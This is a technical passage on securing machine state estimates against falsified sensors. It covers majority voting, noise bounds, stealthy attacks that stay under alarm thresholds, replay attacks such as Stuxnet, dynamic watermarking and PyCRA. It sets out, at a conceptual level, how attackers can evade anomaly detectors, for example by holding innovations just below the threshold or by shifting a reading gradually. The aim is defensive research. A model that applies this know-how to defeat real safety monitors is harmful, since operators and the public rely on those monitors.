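When only one state fits the readings, the software still has to find it. It could go through every set of sensors that might be false and test whether the readings from the rest fit a single state. With 20 sensors and up to 9 false, there are 431,910 sets to try. With 22 sensors and up to 10 false, there are about 1.7 million.

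Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every system is unlikely to exist. Checking whether a system is sparse observable is also hard. But many systems are easier because of how their motion can be split up. A linear system's motion combines basic patterns, called modes, that grow, shrink or oscillate at their own rates. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can each determine a given mode, the software can take a majority vote on it, as with the thermometers. When this holds for every mode, the computing time grows only polynomially. Every sparse observable system whose modes all have different rates meets this condition.

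For the general case, Shoukry and colleagues alternate between two programs. The first guesses which sensors are false, up to the limit s. The second looks for a state that fits the readings of all the others. If there isn't one, it finds a small group of sensors whose readings conflict, and every later guess must count at least one of that group as false. If any two of the 20 sensors are enough to determine the state, and up to 9 are false, a conflicting group needs at most three sensors. There are 1,140 groups of three, so the search takes at most 1,140 rounds. In simulations, the method needed on average 50 times fewer rounds than ruling out one guess at a time, and a second shortcut raised this to 75 times.

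Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method, which minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For thermometers, the resulting estimate is the median. The method can fail if a false sensor responds to the state much more strongly than the genuine ones do, and it gave wrong answers in several of Shoukry and colleagues' tests.

In a certified-command system, the untrusted proposer could search for a state that fits all but s of the sensors and send it to the checker, which would confirm the fit. If the system is 2s-sparse observable, that state must be the true one. Engineers can check sparse observability before the machine goes into service, so this difficult check doesn't slow down each command.

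### How noise limits the result

If genuine thermometers are accurate to within half a degree, two of them can differ by up to 1 degree, so the software has to accept any pair that close. Suppose it averages the pair it accepts. If the water is at 20 degrees, a genuine thermometer may read 20.5 and a false one 21.5, which gives an average of 21. The software would reject the pair if the false reading were any higher, so the attacker can cause an error of at most 1 degree. Without an attack, the error would be at most half a degree.

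Shoukry and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for linear systems. The error is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, however large the false readings are. The multiple can be large if some sets of sensors determine the state poorly. For example, if the software must calculate speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, each accurate to within half a metre, the speed can be wrong by 10 m/s.

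*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) considers Gaussian noise, which has no fixed limit. The paper's software runs Kalman filters on different sets of sensors and looks for a set whose readings stay consistent with its own filter over a long period. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, no method can beat a filter that uses only the genuine sensors, when those are the least informative ones. This is because an attacker can set the false sensors to zero so that they carry no information.

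The method achieves this limit only over a long enough period. Averaging takes about 100 independent readings to reduce noise to a tenth, so a small constant falsification can go undetected for at least that long. The guarantee is also for the average squared error over the period, but a checker needs a bound on the error at the moment it approves a command.

### When all but one may be false

Any method that gives a single answer can fail once half the sensors are false. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by keeping several answers. It makes the usual assumptions of set-membership estimation and also assumes that at most q of the p sensors are false at any time, where q can be as high as p − 1. The attacker may switch to different sensors at every step.

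For each sensor, the software finds the part of the predicted set that fits the reading. It then takes every group of p − q sensors and intersects their sets. At least one group contains only genuine sensors, so its intersection contains the true state. The software can't identify that group, so it keeps every nonempty intersection, and their union is the state enclosure.

In the simplest example, the true state is 4 and three sensors measure it, each accurate to within 0.1 unless it is false. Two of them are false and read about −6, so a majority vote would give −6. The method gives two intervals, from −6.12 to −5.90 and from 3.83 to 4.03, and the true state is in the second. If only one sensor can be false, the method compares pairs of sensors instead and gives a single interval, from 3.88 to 4.03.

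This protection depends on a strong observability condition, that every group of p − q sensors can determine the whole state. If all but one sensor may be false, each must be able to do so alone. Niazi and colleagues simulated a three-storey building in an earthquake, with one set of instruments on each floor. In theory, the instruments on any one floor could determine the motion of all three floors, but in practice some of that motion would barely affect their readings. The simulation therefore assumed that only one of the three sets could be false, which the majority rule also allows. Another simulation had two false sensors out of four, so only the one-number example illustrates the claim that all but one sensor may be false.

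The number of sets can also grow. With three sensors, of which two may be false, each set may split into three at every step, giving up to 59,049 sets after ten steps. *Resilient Set-based State Estimation for Linear Time-Invariant Systems Using Zonotopes* (Niazi, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the method, acknowledges that a carefully designed attack can cause exponential growth. Many sets are empty, and the software can merge those that overlap, but merging makes the enclosure larger. The enclosure is known to stay within a limited size only when fewer than half the sensors are false.

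A large enclosure may leave the checker with no command it can approve. Suppose a cart moving at 20 m/s, which needs 40 metres to stop, detects an obstacle for the first time. Its three rangefinders are accurate to within a metre when they work correctly. One reads 35 metres and the other two read 50. If up to two may be false, the gap is either between 34 and 36 metres or between 49 and 51. The checker can't approve holding speed or even full braking, because the cart could not stop within 34 metres. Keeping the 35-metre reading is valuable if it is genuine, because a majority vote would have hidden the danger. If it is false, the checker still has to refuse both commands.

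An attacker who controls one rangefinder can therefore trigger the backup. Allowing for only one false sensor would prevent this, because the other two would outvote it, but then two false sensors could cause a crash.

### Sensors that fail together

All these methods assume a known maximum number of false sensors, but a single attack can affect several at once. Shoukry and colleagues list three ways to attack sensor readings: running malicious software on the processor that handles them, altering messages on the network, and spoofing the sensor itself. Malicious software on a shared processor can change every reading the processor handles, and one strong source of interference can affect every sensor within range.

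Accidental faults can also have a shared cause, such as a failed power supply, a software bug, a supplier's defective batch or bad weather. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It happened on Air France flight 447, when ice blocked the airspeed probes.

Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors fail together about 3 times in a million. If 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three, that cause alone makes them all fail 50 times in a million. Adding two sensors of the same kind reduces the chance that a majority fail independently to about one in 100 million, but the shared cause still makes all five fail 50 times in a million.

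Counting groups of sensors that can fail from the same cause is safer than counting individual sensors. The proof for individual sensors also applies to groups, so if any one group may be false, the system must stay observable after losing any two groups. Five rangefinders, three of which run the same software, form three groups. The estimate can survive a fault in that software if each group gets one vote, but not if each rangefinder does. Two lidars and two cameras form only two groups when grouped by type, so the estimator can detect that the lidars disagree with the cameras but can't tell which are right.

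In real systems, the groups of sensors that can fail together overlap. A lidar may share a power supply with a camera, which shares a processor with a radar. Engineers have to treat the sensors affected by each shared cause as a separate group and check which sensors remain when any two groups fail.

### What different kinds of sensor add

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail for the same reason. A laser beam can pass through a glass door, but ultrasound bounces off it. Fog can impair both lidar and cameras because they use light, but it affects radar much less. An attacker also needs different equipment for each kind of sensor.

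But variety can make it harder to meet the observability condition. A wheel sensor measures the cart's speed but not the gap to an obstacle, and ultrasound usually works only over a few metres. At 50 metres, a cart with a lidar, an ultrasonic sensor and a wheel sensor has only one measurement of the gap, so it can't correct that measurement if it's false. Different sensors may also share a clock, a mounting or a processor. They can also share a weakness in how software interprets accurate measurements, as with the specially shaped object that the camera and lidar software both missed.

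Testing can reveal a dependence between sensors, but it can't rule one out. Engineers would need about 3 million independent uses without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that two sensors fail together less than once in a million uses. Like any calibration, such a test would not cover new conditions or a deliberate attack.

Engineers therefore have to argue that the sensors are independent, by listing the causes of false readings that they might share and explaining how the design separates the sensors from each one. One overlooked cause can defeat even a strong argument. A certificate that relies on such an argument needs an explicit premise, such as "at most one of these three groups is false". The checker can't test that premise by comparing the readings, because an attacker who controls every group can make them all agree on the same false state. The attacker's main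 remaining constraint is that the readings must fit the machine's expected motion closely enough not to raise an alarm.

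## How far false measurements can shift an estimate without an alarm

The usual alarm goes off when the innovation, the gap between a measurement and the observer's prediction, exceeds a threshold. Drone autopilots already run this kind of test. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the software computes a ratio from each sensor's innovations and rejects the sensor's data when the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio is typically below 0.3 in flight with good sensors.

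Engineers developed such tests to find faults, and an attacker can evade them. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* recounts how researchers showed that falsified data could pass the equivalent test in power-grid software. An attacker who controls every sensor can set the innovation to any value below the threshold without raising an alarm. The harm this allows depends on the threshold, the observer and the machine.

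### Choosing a threshold

As in a satellite receiver, lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more real errors but causes more false alarms. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) notes that false alarms cost money and that too many make a detector unreliable, which is a reason to set the threshold high. Because engineers don't know the fault or the attacker in advance, they often pick the smallest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, according to *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021).

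Engineers commonly assume Gaussian noise when predicting the false-alarm rate, but Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that the real rate can then be much higher than expected. They set the threshold with Chebyshev inequalities, which need only basic properties of the noise, such as its mean and variance. For one sensor and a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent, a Gaussian calculation gives a threshold of 3 standard deviations, while the basic Chebyshev inequality gives about 19. The higher threshold guards against excess false alarms but gives an attacker more than six times as much room to falsify measurements without triggering an alarm.

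Detectors are hard to compare when the attacker knows the threshold. In 2016 Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, pointed out that such an attacker adapts to each detector and always escapes, so every detector scores zero. They proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the system per unit of time, and setting this against the average time between false alarms. (A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but with four readings a second it means an alarm about every four minutes.)

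### The nominal bound and the undetected bound

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculate how large the estimation error can get in a linear system when an attacker may falsify every sensor. They assume that all disturbances, including sensor noise, stay within a limit ε. Once any starting error has died away, the two bounds are:

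nominal bound = N × ε

undetected bound = D × ε + T × ν

The nominal bound applies when the measurements are genuine, and the undetected bound when they are false but raise no alarm. Here ν is the threshold. N is the largest error that disturbances of size 1 can cause while genuine measurements correct the estimate, and D is the largest they can cause when nothing corrects it. T is the largest error that false innovations of size 1 can cause. The undetected bound is no larger than the nominal one if

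D × ε + T × ν ≤ N × ε.

The attacker's strategy doesn't appear in this condition, so engineers can check it before the machine goes into service.

A system with a single state x shows where the numbers come from. Suppose it follows

rate of change of x = −x + u + w

where u is the command and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 either way. Left alone, x returns to zero, as a warm tank cools to room temperature. Control engineers call the controlled system a plant and say that this one has a pole at −1. A sensor measures x with noise v of at most 0.1, and the observer corrects its estimate at a rate of 2 times the innovation. That factor of 2 is the observer's gain. The estimation error e then follows

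genuine measurements: rate of change of e = −3e + w − 2v

false measurements: rate of change of e = −e + w − 2a

where a is the innovation that the attacker chooses.

With genuine measurements, w and v can push the error up at a rate of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The term −3e balances this when e reaches 0.1, which is the nominal bound. The innovation, e + v, therefore never exceeds 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 never gives a false alarm.

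An attacker can hold the innovation at −0.2 indefinitely. The push on the error is then up to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and only the plant's tendency to settle, the term −e, opposes it. The error can therefore reach 0.5, five times the nominal bound, without an alarm.

For any plant with one state, a pole at −p and an observer gain of K, the same calculation gives

undetected bound ÷ nominal bound = 1 + 2K/p

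when the threshold is just high enough to prevent false alarms. The noise limits cancel out, so with the same gain, a better sensor shrinks both bounds but leaves the ratio at five. The ratio is larger for a plant that settles slowly. In a simulated example with two states, one of which settled at only a fifth of the rate of the plant above, Stafström and colleagues calculated a nominal bound of 1.22 and an undetected bound of 19.37, almost 16 times as large.

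These are worst cases, and reaching them may take unlucky disturbances that the attacker doesn't control. But the undetected bound is usually close to the true worst case. Across 1,000 randomly generated systems with an observer that Stafström and colleagues had designed, the bound exceeded the true worst case by at most 7 per cent in 90 per cent of the systems, and never by more than 44 per cent.

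### Why avoiding every false alarm helps the attacker

A threshold that never gives a false alarm has to allow every innovation that genuine measurements can produce. An attacker can therefore imitate the innovations that accompany the worst nominal error, so the error bound under an undetected attack is at least as large as the nominal bound. Stafström and colleagues show that the two bounds can be equal only if the disturbance that causes the largest error also causes the largest innovation, and say that their condition for equality rarely holds in practice. They conclude that a system may have to tolerate some false alarms to meet the condition.

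Even that may not be enough, because if the attacker keeps the innovation at zero, the observer receives no corrections and the error can still reach D × ε. With any threshold above zero, the condition therefore requires N to be larger than D, meaning that the guaranteed error is larger with the sensor than without it. This can happen because engineers often design observers for a small average error rather than for the worst case. But if the sensor improves the guaranteed accuracy, the attacker can always take away some of that improvement. In the example with one state, N and D both equal 1, so no threshold above zero meets the condition.

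### Position has no bound

The error that false measurements can cause without an alarm is bounded only because the plant is stable. The true state and the estimate follow the same model, so in a stable plant they converge even when the measurements are useless. Position is a pure integrator, meaning that it only adds up past movements, so an error in its estimate does not shrink on its own. If a cart is 15 metres further along the track than its software calculates, that error remains until a genuine measurement corrects the estimate.

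The ratio 1 + 2K/p has no finite value when p = 0. For a pure integrator measured in metres, with the same gain and disturbances as before, the nominal bound is 0.15 metres and the lowest threshold without false alarms is 0.25 metres. An attacker who holds the innovation at that threshold can shift the estimate by half a metre every second, or 15 metres in half a minute, and can continue indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

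Stafström and colleagues prove that the estimation error an attack can cause without an alarm has no finite bound for any unstable plant whose sensors may all be false. Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a related theorem for attackers who control only some of the sensors, in which case the error can stay bounded if enough of the others are genuine. They count integrators as unstable, which matters for a moving cart. Friction can make the cart's speed settle, so its speed error may have a bound, but the gap to an obstacle depends on position, which integrates speed and whose error may therefore have no bound.

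### What a certificate can assume

Calibration on genuine measurements can reveal the nominal error bound but not how much error false measurements can cause without an alarm. In the example with one state, a million calibration runs would never show an error above 0.1, yet an attacker can cause an error of 0.5. A checker with a margin of 0.1 would then pass commands that are unsafe in the true state. In a simulation by Stafström and colleagues, falsified measurements made a safety filter with a nominal margin accept unsafe commands.

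For a stable plant, a certificate can use the better premise that the innovation has stayed below the threshold since a time when the error was known to be small. The checker can test this itself. If the model and the disturbance limits are also correct, the undetected bound holds for any set of false measurements, because physics limits how far an attacker can shift the estimate.

The attacker must not also be able to change the commands. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who knows the system and can falsify both measurements and commands can carry out a provably undetectable attack. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the link to the actuator is secure because the controller is close to it. A checker could also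 be installed close to the actuator.

### Wider margins and stricter alarms

The most direct remedy is to use the undetected bound as the margin. In the simulation with the safety filter, this kept the system safe with both genuine and false measurements, but the margin was almost 16 times as wide. Stafström and colleagues warn that such a wide margin might harm performance. The remedy doesn't work for position, because no margin is wide enough.

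Lowering the threshold reduces the undetected bound in proportion to the change in T × ν. In the one-state example, halving the threshold to 0.1 lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.3, and no threshold can bring it below 0.1. A lower threshold can also cause false alarms, each of which would start the backup. Stafström and colleagues simulated 1,000 random systems for 100 seconds each and found that many could use three-quarters of the no-false-alarm threshold without many more alarms. The simulated noise was random and independent, so the worst combinations were rare. A steady wind or slope could cause more alarms.

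An alarm with memory can do better than one that tests each reading separately. The CUSUM test keeps a running score:

new score = old score + |innovation| − δ, or zero if this is negative

The detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Engineers set δ slightly above the average size of a normal innovation, so a persistent deviation above δ eventually triggers the alarm. If δ were 0.06 metres in the integrator example, the attacker could keep shifting the estimate by only 0.12 metres a second instead of 0.5, and would need about two minutes to shift it by 15 metres.

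Urbina and colleagues compared an alarm without memory with CUSUM on a real water-treatment testbed. A tank's water level was an integrator, because pumps and valves moved water at rates that didn't depend on the level. The tank would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. In attacks lasting 40 minutes on average, the alarm without memory prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. CUSUM could prevent one while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

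That result holds for attacks of limited length. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, where the acid would damage pipes and filters. With the best of three models for predicting the pH, this would take more than five minutes, compared with less than three for the others, but Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that no detector they tested could prevent it forever. For an integrator, a checker can therefore limit only how fast the error grows, and needs to know when it last had a trustworthy position. (Watermarks, which are secret signals added to the commands, offer a stronger test.)

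### Trusting the measurements less

Engineers can also lower the observer's gain, so that each innovation moves the estimate less. The table shows the effect on the one-state plant if a better sensor limits the noise to 0.02. The threshold is always just high enough to prevent false alarms.

| Observer gain | Nominal bound | Undetected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.147 |
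| 2 | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.491 |

A high observer gain makes the best use of an accurate sensor but also leaves the estimate most exposed to false measurements. At zero gain, the observer does not use the sensor's measurements, so the attacker has no influence on the estimate.

For larger systems, Stafström and colleagues compute a gain that balances the two errors according to a weight the designer chooses. On 100 random stable systems, their observers brought the undetected bound closer to the nominal one than a Kalman filter did, but their nominal bound was usually larger.

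Huisman and colleagues redesign a working controller. They look for alternatives that behave identically when there are no disturbances or attacks but respond differently to false measurements. They then choose the one with the smallest computed bound on the states that an undetected attacker and the disturbances could together push the system into. This preserves normal performance, but it requires the untouched sensors to reveal every unstable part of the motion. If all the sensors may be giving false measurements, redesigning the controller can't bound a position error.

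### Stabilising the machine locally

Stafström and colleagues suggest getting a finite bound for an unstable plant by adding a local controller that stabilises it using trusted measurements. If a local controller adds −x to the integrator's command, the integrator becomes the plant with a pole at −1, and its undetected error can't exceed 0.5. The controller needs the true position, so this remedy mainly suits machines whose onboard sensors are trustworthy but send readings to a remote observer over an insecure network. An onboard checker could use the trusted position directly. Local stabilisation also changes how the machine moves, because it constantly pulls the cart towards one point on the track.

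Some machines settle without any sensor. A tank that drains through a hole loses water faster when it is fuller, so its level is stable, unlike the level in the testbed. Such an effect can't stabilise the position of a vehicle that has to travel.

Jovanov and Pajic show that occasional trusted measurements are enough to keep the estimate's error bounded, even if every other measurement is false and the attacker knows the schedule. Sensors attach an authentication code to only some of their messages, because car networks often lack the capacity to authenticate them all. For a cart whose software estimates position and speed from a position sensor, pairs of consecutive authenticated readings are enough, as long as the gap between pairs has a fixed limit. In three simulated automotive cases, authenticating fewer than 10 per cent of messages gave satisfactory control.

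The bound depends on the time between authenticated readings. If one arrives every ten seconds in the integrator example, the attacker can shift the estimate for five seconds but must bring it back over the next five, so the error reaches about 2.5 metres if disturbances are ignored. More frequent authentication reduces this error. But authentication doesn't help against a false light pulse, and a local controller that relies on a rangefinder affected by one will steer by the wrong position.

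## Testing a sensor with a secret signal

An attacker can get past the innovation alarm by replaying readings that the machine produced earlier, since these fit its expected motion and passed the alarm the first time. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them to the monitoring system while it drove the centrifuges outside their safe range.

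*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the alarm stays silent. The estimates of a well-designed observer soon stop depending on its starting point, so it follows the recording just as it followed the original readings, with innovations of the same size. The only sign may be a jump when the recording begins. If the machine repeats a cycle, the attacker can avoid this jump by waiting to start the recording until it matches the current readings.

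In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a countermeasure called physical watermarking. The defender adds a small, secret random signal, the watermark, to each command. The current watermark affects genuine measurements but not recorded ones, which reflect an earlier watermark.

### A worked example

Suppose the state x of a machine follows

next x = 0.9x + u + e + w

where u is the command, e is the watermark and w is an unknown disturbance. Both e and w are random with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1. The detector receives a reading z of the state and computes the residual, the part of the next reading that it can't explain:

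r = next z − 0.9z − u − e

If the readings are honest, everything cancels except w, so the residual has a variance of 0.01.

Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, works out what happens under replay. The recorded readings obey the same equation, but with the old command, watermark and disturbance. The controller calculates its command from the replayed reading, so if it always gives the same command for the same reading, the old and new commands cancel. This leaves

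r = old w + old e − e.

These three terms are independent, so the variance is 0.03. Without a watermark, the residual would be just the old disturbance, with a variance of 0.01, and the detector could not distinguish the recording from live data.

The detector needs many residuals to distinguish the two variances. If it averages the squares of the last 50 and raises an alarm above 0.0173, it gives a false alarm on one genuine set in 1,000 and misses fewer than one replayed set in 100. For a cart that needs four commands a second, collecting 50 residuals takes 12.5 seconds, and at 20 m/s the cart travels 250 metres in that time. That delay may be short enough to save a centrifuge or a slowly filling tank, but it is too long for checking the next command to a fast vehicle.

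The watermark also disturbs the machine when no one is attacking it. With the controller u = −0.4z and genuine readings, it doubles the variance of x, raising the standard deviation from 0.115 to 0.163. The average squared command, including the watermark, rises almost sevenfold. A watermark with a variance of 0.001 would raise the variance of x by only 10 per cent, but the same test would then need about 1,800 residuals. Because the detector has access to the watermark e, it can instead multiply each residual by e. The products average zero for genuine readings and −0.001 under replay, and this test needs only about 350 residuals.

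Engineers therefore look for the watermark that gives the best detection within a limit on how much it worsens control. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) train software to vary the watermark's strength, keeping it low in normal operation and raising it when the detector's output suggests an attack. They tested this on an emulated machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a physical stepper motor, and report faster detection with less disturbance than the watermarking schemes they compared it with.

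### Two tests for any false reading

An attacker who controls a sensor can do more than replay. Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar analysed arbitrary false readings in 2017, in *Dynamic Watermarking*. In their scheme, the actuator adds the watermark itself and then runs two tests on the reported measurements. In the worked example, these are:

- With the watermark subtracted, as in r, the average squared residual must settle at 0.01.
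- Without the watermark subtracted, it must settle at 0.02, the combined variance of e and w.

Replayed data fail the first test but pass the second, because they contain an old watermark of the right size. If the attacker instead always reports exactly what the controller expects, 0.9z + u, then r is −e, which has a variance of 0.01, so the reports pass the first test. They fail the second test, which gives zero.

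The theorem covers every strategy available to an attacker who doesn't know the watermark. The distortion v is the amount the attacker adds to r. If both tests hold in the long run, the average of v² is zero. The first test requires v + w to have the same average square as w alone, so the attacker can add a distortion only by cancelling part of the disturbance w. But even an attacker who sees the true state sees only the sum of e and w. Cancelling some of w therefore also cancels some of e, which the second test detects.

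A small distortion matters only if its effects add up. The error in the reported state follows

next error = 0.9 × error + v

so old errors die away, and the average squared error is zero too. Position has a factor of 1 instead of 0.9, and its errors stay. A single false jump of 15 metres adds nothing to the long-run average of v², but the reported position is wrong from then on. Even in a stable system, the guarantee covers only a long-run average and not the reading that a checker is using now.

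A detector based on recent residuals would catch the jump, but a gradual shift is much harder to detect. Suppose the cart's position has the same disturbance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step, and the attacker adds 2 millimetres to the error at each step. After 7,500 steps, about half an hour, the reported position is 15 metres out. The average residual over those steps has shifted by less than twice its own standard deviation, which could easily happen by chance. The watermark doesn't help, because the false reading is the true position plus an offset, so it still responds to the watermark correctly.

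Satchidanandan and Kumar's proofs are for linear systems. According to Aftabi and colleagues, work on such watermarks now covers systems with several inputs and outputs, systems whose state the sensors measure only in part, and some non-Gaussian noise. Most of this work still assumes a linear model.

### A robot joint and a robot that sees

Chen and colleagues extend watermarking to nonlinear machines by replacing exact variances with bounds. They calculate the highest value the alarm signal can reach with honest data, given limits on the noise. They also calculate the lowest value it can have during a replay, which depends on how much the current watermark differs from the recorded one. If the lowest replay value is always above the highest honest value, a threshold between them detects every replay and causes no false alarms.

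Simulations tested the method on a robot arm with one link, with 1,000 runs for each setting. A watermark that switched at random between two fixed values detected every replay, after 1.22 seconds on average, when the limit on the disturbance it could cause was loose. With a stricter limit, it detected 69.5 per cent of replays. Designing the watermark, controller and observer together raised this to 99.6 per cent, but detection took 6 seconds on average and nearly 30 at the longest.

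The lower bound is useful only if the measurement responds to a command immediately. If the response takes time to build up, as a position does after a change in motor force, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues say that designers can avoid this problem by adding a direct channel from the command to the measured output, which the simulated sensor already had.

Cameras are harder still to test, because no equation predicts the next image. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses one neural network to compress each image to 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers will change over the next four images, given the watermarked commands. A persistent mismatch between the predicted and actual numbers raises the software's estimated probability of an attack.

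In the simulated test, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaced the live images with a recording that started from a matching state. In 29 of 30 replays, the estimate crossed the alarm level only after the attack began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other replay, it crossed the level both before and after the attack began. Without the watermark, the software detected none of the 30 replays, which is good evidence that detection depended on the watermark. However, 6 of 30 runs without an attack also caused an alarm.

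In a separate test, a backup stopped the robot when the estimate stayed above 90 per cent. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 replays without the backup, and in none with it. The backup used measurements of the robot's own joints and motion, which Parameshwaran and colleagues assume the attacker can't falsify. They don't claim a formal safety guarantee, and delays in a real robot's sensors and motors could change the results.

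### Random silences

A sensor that emits its own signal can carry the secret in that signal, so the machine's motion needn't change. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) develops one such method, PyCRA, which they had introduced the year before. The sensor stops emitting at random moments. The object it measures can only reflect energy, so the returning signal should die away. If a signal continues, someone else is producing it.

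An attacker can't predict when the sensor will go silent, so the attacker can only try to switch off as soon as it does. But the attacker's equipment can't stop instantly. A coil, for example, takes time to lose its magnetic field. PyCRA looks for the false signal that remains during this delay.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade and could hide what remains of the attacker's. In one example, the attacker's signal disappeared within 2 milliseconds, while the sensor's took 35. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal will fade, subtracts the prediction and raises an alarm if too much is left. If the model is inaccurate, perhaps because the sensor has aged or warmed up, the designer has to allow a larger remainder, which lets the attacker interfere more without raising an alarm.

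### Results on a wheel sensor

The main tests used a magnetic encoder, a sensor that measures wheel speed. It produces a magnetic field near a toothed metal ring, and the passing teeth make the returning signal rise and fall at a frequency that gives the speed. Anti-lock brakes depend on such sensors. In a simulation of braking on ice, a falsely low speed reading from one rear wheel sent the car skidding off the road.

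On the test bench, a ring from a Mazda produced a signal at 71 hertz while a second coil injected false frequencies from 60 to just over 400 hertz. The team could set how long the attacker took to react to each silence. When the sensor took 10,000 samples a second, PyCRA reliably recognised attackers that took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to react. At 30,000 samples a second, that minimum fell to 100 to 200 microseconds. Shoukry and colleagues surveyed commercial coils and concluded that any powerful enough for the attack would take much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

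PyCRA could also recover the true speed. During a silence, the signal from the real ring fades as the model predicts, but the attacker's signal doesn't, so the software can identify its frequency and ignore it. This took longer than detection and usually worked only if the attacker took 10 to 15 milliseconds to react to the silence. In the paper's example, the speed reading stayed stable throughout an attack that would have misled an ordinary encoder.

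The attacker must also decide when to start again. To make this harder, PyCRA adds a "confusion phase" after each silence, in which the sensor transmits at reduced strength for a random time before returning to full power. The attacker has to pick this weak signal out of noise, and halving its strength quadruples the time needed to detect it with the same reliability, because noise averages out slowly.

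If the attacker waits before restarting, the sensor gets a period of clean readings, but restarting too early reveals the attack. A 1 per cent risk of restarting too early at each silence gives at least a 63 per cent chance of revealing the attack within 100 silences. An attacker with a quieter receiver would have a shorter wait, so the confusion phase doesn't delay all attackers equally.

### The race between attacker and sensor

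Later work defeated timing-based detection with attack equipment that reacted faster than the sensor could sample. Detection requires the false signal to last long enough after the sensor goes silent for the sensor to measure it. In the encoder tests, this took between three and seven sampling intervals. An attacker can't physically react instantly, but one who stops the false signal within a single interval may leave nothing to detect.

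Shoukry and colleagues point out that faster sampling shortens the delay PyCRA needs, and that good microcontrollers could take 200,000 samples a second. But a manufacturer has to choose the sensor's electronics years before an attack, and the attacker can buy newer equipment.

Even with faster sampling, silences don't stop an attacker who hides the real echo from the cart's rangefinder and sends back a delayed copy of each laser pulse. When the rangefinder skips a pulse, the attacker has nothing to copy and sends nothing, so the rangefinder receives nothing, just as it would without an attack. Random pulse timing doesn't stop this attacker either, nor does a code in the pulse if the attacker copies the whole pulse.

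### What a checker would have to assume

A checker could reject any state estimate whose sensors hadn't recently passed one of these tests. The certificate would then need premises about the test as well as the machine.

The watermark has to stay secret. Someone who can read the final command on the network and knows how the controller works can subtract the controller's part and obtain the watermark. Chen and colleagues let their attacker alter the commands, but assume that the attacker knows nothing about the system, including the watermark. That assumption is reasonable for someone who can only record and replay, but not for a former employee.

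The test also requires the actuator to apply the watermark, because the response can't be used to check the sensor if the machine never received the signal. The proposer is untrusted, so the checker or the actuator must add the watermark after the proposer issues its command. The machine then carries out a command slightly different from the certified one, and the proof has to cover the difference. A Gaussian watermark has no largest value, so the designer would have to cut off its extremes or use a watermark of fixed size.

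Finally, the attacker must not be able to calculate the right response. An attacker who has the watermark and a good model of the machine can simulate readings that pass every test. If the attacker can read the genuine measurements, they may not even need a model, as with the slow shift in the cart's position.

Even if all these premises hold, the tests cover only what the machine can influence. A thermometer or a satellite receiver emits nothing, so it has no signal to silence. A watermark in the commands can test a passive sensor if the machine's movements affect its readings, as they did with the robot's camera. But it can't test a reading of the outside temperature, which stays the same however the machine moves. It also doesn't authenticate everything in a camera image. In the robot simulation, an attacker could keep the live picture of the robot and replace only the person's arm with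 a recording. The image would still show the robot responding to the watermark, wherever the person's real arm was.

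## Sensors that sign their readings: tachographs, meters and cameras

A camera that signed every image would make that substitution harder. If the attacker pasted a recorded arm into the live picture after it left the camera, the picture would no longer match its signature. The attacker would instead have to steal the camera's key, get the camera to sign the altered picture, or put something misleading in front of the lens.

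For 20 years, lorries and coaches have carried sensors with cryptographic protection. A tachograph records a vehicle's speed and distance and its driver's hours, so that inspectors can enforce limits on driving time. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), the first digital version came into use on 1 May 2006. Drivers and their employers can gain by falsifying the records, so tachographs show what happens when the people who hold an authenticated sensor want false readings. People who hold electricity meters and cameras may also gain by falsifying their output.

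### What a valid signature establishes

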